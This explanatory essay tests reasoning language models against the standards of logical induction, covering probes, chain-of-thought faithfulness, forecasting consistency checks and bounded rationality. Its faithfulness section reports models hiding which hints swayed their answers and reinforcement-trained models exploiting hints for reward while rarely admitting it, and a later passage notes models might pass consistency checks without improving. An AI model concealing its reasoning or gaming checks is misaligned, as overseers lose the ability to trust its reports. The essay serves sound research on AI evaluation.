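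Answers to some legal questions can be partly checked. In *Catala* (2021), Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko present a programming language for writing laws as code. While formalising the rules for French family benefits, they found a bug in the government's implementation. A reasoning model could use such a formalisation to prove that a family is entitled to a particular amount, given its income and the ages of its children. The proof would not establish that the family had reported its income correctly. Where a law uses a word such as "reasonable", a person would have to decide whether it applies before the checker could run.

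## Testing a reasoning model against the standards of logical induction

If nobody can state a question formally, a user has to rely on the model's own probability that its answer is right. Logical inductors assign such probabilities with a guarantee that no efficient trader can exploit them, but Garrabrant and colleagues' proof of that guarantee uses resources that a reasoning model mostly lacks.

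### What the proof uses

| Used in the proof | Logical inductor | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | A written list that grows over time | A probability only when someone asks for one |
| Time | An endless sequence of days, with more computation each day | One chain of thought within a fixed budget |
| Feedback | A growing list of theorems | None after training, unless a tool or a person supplies it |
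| Correction | Prices that respond to every efficient trader | Fixed weights |

The fixed weights matter most because they keep the model from correcting a mistake it makes every time. If it gives 60% to some provable sentence whenever anyone asks, a trader can exploit it by buying one share a day, as in the earlier example of "1 + 1 = 2". A logical inductor could make the same mistake for a billion days, because changing its prices on finitely many days never breaks the criterion, but it has to correct the mistake eventually.

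Letting the model look up theorems would fix this error but not the general problem. Because the model's budget is fixed, an efficient trader can contain a copy of it and compute each answer in advance. The trader can then bet on sentences about the model's answers, as in the earlier argument that no polynomial-time program can be a logical inductor over arithmetic.

A fixed model that runs forever can't meet the criterion, applied literally. Real models eventually stop, and for them the literal criterion rules out nothing. If a developer retires a model after a million answers, nobody can win an unlimited amount from it, and any million days of prices could be the start of a logical inductor.

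A developer could restore some of the missing resources by retraining the model every month on newly checked proofs and giving it a larger budget each time. Each round of training would then correspond to a day. But the inductor's market maker reads the traders' formulas before it sets any price, whereas training doesn't search for prices that no efficient trader can beat. A developer could also treat each step in a chain of thought as a day. But the model writes those steps itself and some may be false, whereas a deductive process lists only theorems.

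### What counts as the model's belief

An inductor's belief in a sentence is its price. For a reasoning model there are at least three candidates, and they can disagree.

One candidate is the probability the model states. As the results on calibrated confidence showed, training can make these numbers fairly accurate on familiar questions. A second candidate is the frequency of an answer over many samples. This can be misleading, because a model that considers "yes" 60% likely and always gives its best answer will say "yes" every time. The third is something in the model's internal state, which researchers try to read with a probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers inside the network.

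In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared internal states with written reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes to predict a model's final answer to a multiple-choice question from its internal states partway through the chain of thought. They also cut chains short and made the model answer immediately, and asked another language model to judge from the text alone whether the chain had reached an answer.

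On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly test recall, the probes could often identify the final answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of the probes and the text reader rose more closely together. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between the rates at which the probes and the text reader improved along the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text lagged behind the probes even on hard questions.

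These probes predict the model's answer, which is not quite the same as the probability the model assigns to that answer being true. A forecaster who has decided to say "yes" may still think "no" has a 40% chance. A trader would need to know which of these quantities determines the model's bets.

### Whether the written chain reflects the computation

If the chain of thought were a complete record of how the model reached its answer, testing the text would also test the model's beliefs. To check whether it is complete, researchers have asked models the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer. When the hint changes the model's answer, they look at whether the chain of thought mentions the hint, as a faithful one would.

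*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the 2025 paper found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

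Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs in total. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to the user's opinion (53.9%).

The measured rates also depend on how researchers decide whether a chain acknowledges a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall acknowledgment rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the chains but only about 28.6% of the final answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than non-reasoning models do. Chains of thought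 therefore contain some information about what influenced an answer, but not necessarily all of it.

A chain can also continue after the model has settled on its answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut chains after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They kept only chains in which reasoning had substantially raised the model's confidence in its answer. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. Depending on the benchmark, the jump came on average 13% to 23% of the way through the chain for Google's gemma-4-26B and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. After the jump, the model often continued to express doubt and recheck its answer.

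To test whether the later text mattered, Scalena and colleagues altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump and removed everything after it, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the jump and left the earlier text intact, it stayed the same in 95%. With 50% of the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison is biased towards finding the later text unimportant, because the model could still read a complete and correct derivation when only the later text was changed. The later text still had some influence, since changing half of its numbers altered more than a quarter of the answers.

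### An arbitrage with three prices

Whatever counts as a model's belief, anyone can ask the model for probabilities and check whether they are consistent with each other. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices become coherent in the limit, but the same guarantee for a reasoning model would not ensure that it passes this check. They point out that a reasoner with only that guarantee could assign 100% to both "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" until it had run the program.

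Suppose a model gives these probabilities about a bill in parliament:

- It passes in the first half of the year: 40%.
- It passes in the second half of the year: 25%.
- It passes this year: 50%.

The full-year probability should equal the sum of the two half-year probabilities, which is 65%. A trader can sell one share of each half-year claim for a total of 65 cents and buy one share of the full-year claim for 50 cents, which leaves 15 cents.

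| What happens | First-half share (sold) | Second-half share (sold) | Full-year share (bought) | Trader's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in the first half | −$1 | $0 | +$1 | $0.15 |
| Passes in the second half | $0 | −$1 | +$1 | $0.15 |
| Does not pass | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0.15 |

The trader doesn't need an opinion about the bill, and can prove that the probabilities are wrong before anyone knows whether it passes.

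In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues turned this idea into a test. They treat the model's probabilities as the opening prices of a market maker whose prices move with every trade, which limits how much anyone can win. A trader who moves the price of a claim from F to p earns ln(p/F) dollars if the claim is true and ln((1 − p)/(1 − F)) if it is false. They measure an inconsistency by the largest profit a trader can guarantee. In the example, the trader does best by moving the prices to about 35%, 21% and 56%, which are consistent, and is guaranteed a profit of about 1.7 cents. A set of forecasts fails the test if the guaranteed profit is at least 1 cent, roughly what a trader could earn from a forecaster who gave 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation.

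The researchers wrote ten such checks and applied them to questions from forecasting websites and questions based on news articles. They asked the model each question separately. The table shows five of the checks for OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model. The last column gives the correlation, across forecasters, between the size of their inconsistencies and their Brier scores. It leaves out forecasters that scored worse than always answering 50%.

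| Requirement | Failures, website questions | Failures, news questions | Correlation with Brier score (website, news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 100% | 58% | 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same probability | 56% | 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| A claim is no more likely than what it implies | 27% | 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| The three prices add up, as in the example | 60% | 63% | 0.20, 0.63 |
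| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |

Newer models may do much better than o1-mini, but the method works for any model that states probabilities. It is especially useful for questions that will take years to resolve, and Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on forecasts for 2028. However, some checks are easy to pass. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the checks for negation and rewording, but fails the one for conditional probabilities, because 50% of 50% is 25%. This may help explain why that check was the best guide to accuracy.

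### Whether the model's next change is predictable

Consistency can also apply across time. If a forecaster expects to be more confident tomorrow, she already has a reason to be more confident today. A Bayesian's expected future probability therefore equals her current one, a condition called the martingale property. In the limit, logical inductors satisfy a version of this property called no expected net update.

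He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether language models have this property while they reason. GPT-4o read the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted the line

$$b_{\text{later}}-b_{\text{now}}\;=\;M\,b_{\text{now}}+c+\text{error},$$

where M is the Martingale Score. If the property holds, M should be close to zero. A positive M means that beliefs which start high tend to rise relative to those that start low. For example, if M = 0.1, a claim that starts at 0.8 moves up by 0.05 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.3.

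The experiments tested six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. Each model answered without special instructions, when asked to think critically, and when told to defend its initial view. With chain-of-thought reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. Asking for critical thinking made little difference overall. Oddly, all three negative scores came from paper decisions when models were told to defend their initial view.

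When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions instead, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. The tendency therefore seems to depend on both the model and how it reasons.

He et al. call a positive score "belief entrenchment", by analogy with people who interpret new evidence in favour of what they already think. Higher scores went with lower accuracy in forecasting, but not in paper decisions.

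Other explanations are possible. The martingale property holds under the forecaster's own probabilities, as calibration does in Dawid's theorem. If a model's first impressions are too cautious, good reasoning will predictably move them away from 50%. For instance, if claims that start at 70% are true 75% of the time and those that start at 30% are true 25% of the time, correcting both errors produces a score of 0.25. A model may also have settled on an answer internally but express it gradually in its text. The rated belief would then rise predictably after the internal one had stopped changing.

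Random errors in the ratings are a less likely explanation, because if the first rating is too high by chance, the next will tend to be lower, which pushes the score down. On small samples, GPT-4o's ratings also correlated with those of two human judges at 0.88 and 0.72. Of the six models, only DeepSeek-R1 was trained to write long chains of thought. Its nine chain-of-thought scores were all significantly positive, but He and colleagues did not study such models systematically.

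### Withstanding a finite list of traders

A system with a fixed computing budget cannot avoid exploitation by every efficient trader, but it might avoid exploitation by a chosen list of them. Defensive forecasting does this for one forecast at a time, and the market maker from logical induction can do it for many related claims at once.

Suppose there are 100 traders, each with a budget of $1, and the market maker sets prices so that their average profit never exceeds one cent. If one trader has won G dollars, the other 99 have lost at most $1 each, so the average profit is at least (G − 99)/100 dollars. This means that no trader can ever win more than $100, no matter how many questions there are. Unlike the original criterion, this gives a numerical bound that applies after any number of steps.

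The system needs each trader's formula before it sets its prices, and it needs to receive the answers to its questions. If the answers never arrive, the traders' money stays tied up in unsettled bets and they can no longer bet against bad prices. Checking how much each trader could still lose can also take a lot of computation, since 30 unsettled yes-or-no claims have about a billion possible combinations of answers.

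Paleka and colleagues tried a simpler wrapper around GPT-4o-mini. It asks the model several related questions, treats the answers as prices, calculates where a trader would push them, and returns the adjusted price for the original question. This doesn't guarantee consistency, because the wrapper adjusts each question using a different set of related questions. Suppose three wordings of a question receive 50%, 60% and 70%. If the wrapper compares each wording with the next, it returns about 55% for the first and 65% for the second, which are still inconsistent. A market maker would avoid this by setting all the prices together.

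Repeating the adjustment made the forecasts more consistent on the checks that the wrapper used. But it did not reliably improve consistency on other checks, or accuracy. A guarantee against a list of traders likewise does not cover errors that no trader on the list can detect.

### Learning from the rewards of its own choices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) considers an agent that makes a series of choices instead of setting prices. Each time, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward, which is between 0 and 1, and then receives the actual reward. The agent also has a set of hypotheses, which are programs that each output a recommended option and a promised reward.

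The agent has to meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent may keep ignoring its recommendations only if it has followed them on some occasions and the total shortfall between predicted and actual rewards on those occasions grows without limit.

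For example, suppose the agent can repeatedly choose between a payment of 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and predicts a reward of 0.6. This prediction is always correct, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimates of its own reward must eventually stay at 0.6 or above. Since those estimates can't be too high on average, the agent must earn about 0.6 per round. If it can't predict the digits, betting on them earns only 0.5 on average, so it must learn to take the payment almost every time.

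Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The winner pays its bid, chooses the option and receives the reward. A hypothesis that starts with $2 and repeatedly promises $0.90 but delivers $0.50 has $0.80 left after three wins, too little to bid what it promises. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so it can try again occasionally.

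The only feedback the agent needs is the reward of the option it chose, not a list of theorems or the rewards of the other options. It needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses it considers, although Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under mild conditions it can't run within the same time limit. A developer could therefore run an auction among several language models or prompts, using a score for each answer as the reward. Learning would happen through the auction, so the models' weights could stay fixed.

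The guarantee is again asymptotic, and because it concerns rewards, it doesn't ensure that a system's probabilities are consistent with one another. It is an open question whether a modified version could imply the kinds of coherence that logical inductors have.

### The best estimate that an efficient program can give

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, considers questions drawn from a distribution. In his example, a friend offers a bet on whether the number on a passing car's licence plate, 7614829, is prime. The number is too hard to factor in one's head, but it's easy to see that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Together with the density of primes, this suggests a probability of about 22%. The number is composite (271 × 28,099), but 22% was a sensible estimate for someone with so little time.

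Let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P that runs in polynomial time is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,(P(x)-f(x))^2\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\,(Q(x)-f(x))^2+\varepsilon ,$$

where ε becomes small as the parameter that sets the size of the questions grows. Kosoy proves that, under further conditions, optimal estimators are calibrated and their probabilities approximately obey the usual rules for sums and conditional probabilities.

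An efficient estimator needs solved questions from the same distribution, or at least estimates of their answers that are right on average. These can be available even when the questions are hard. For instance, someone can choose two large primes, multiply them, and ask whether the smaller one ends in 1. She knows the answer because she chose the primes, but others may be unable to work it out from the product. Kosoy's estimator tries every program up to a certain length on solved questions and uses the one with the smallest squared error. With programs of up to 20 bits, it would need 160,000 solved questions and over 300 billion program runs.

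Kosoy proves that an optimal estimator still exists without solved questions if it may use a short string of helpful information for each size of question. But that string may be impossible to compute. For some problems, no optimal estimator exists without such help.

Kosoy's standard suits a model with fixed weights better than logical induction does, because it averages over a distribution of questions and does not require endless corrections. However, it guarantees nothing about the model's answers to unusual questions.

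### Whether training approximates these standards

Kosoy's construction gives some reason to expect training to approximate Kosoy's standard. The construction selects the program with the smallest error on solved examples, and training searches for weights in much the same way. The Brier reward for stated confidence also uses the same squared error.

Squared error also penalises inconsistency. In the example of the bill, replacing 40%, 25% and 50% with 35%, 20% and 55% lowers the total Brier penalty over the three claims by 0.0075 whatever happens to the bill. A model with the lowest possible expected penalty therefore can't make this kind of mistake. Paleka and colleagues found that more accurate forecasters tended to be more consistent, which fits this argument, although they note that better models may simply be better at both.

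But 0.0075 is small compared with the total penalty, which lies between about 0.47 and 0.97 in the example. Training could come close to the best score and still leave many such errors in place. Training also doesn't try every short program, so gradient descent can miss a simple rule that an exhaustive search would find, as with the parity of ten secret bits.

As in bounded inductive rationality, a model trained by reinforcement learning learns only from the rewards for the answers it gives. But the theory requires the agent to keep testing hypotheses that promise higher rewards. Reinforcement learning can only reward strategies that the model tries, and the model stops testing when training ends.

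The theory of logical induction doesn't specify how close to its standards a trained model should come. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory sets no upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimates of how much computation particular tasks require. A developer therefore can't use it to predict how many inconsistencies a model of a given size will have after a given amount of training.

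A reasoning model will probably be approximately consistent on the kinds of question that are common in training, and much less consistent on unusual combinations of them. Training directly on consistency checks might help, but the model could learn to pass those checks without becoming more accurate. Paleka and colleagues suggest training a second model to look for checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. Much like a trader, the second model would find new inconsistencies as the forecaster corrected the old ones.
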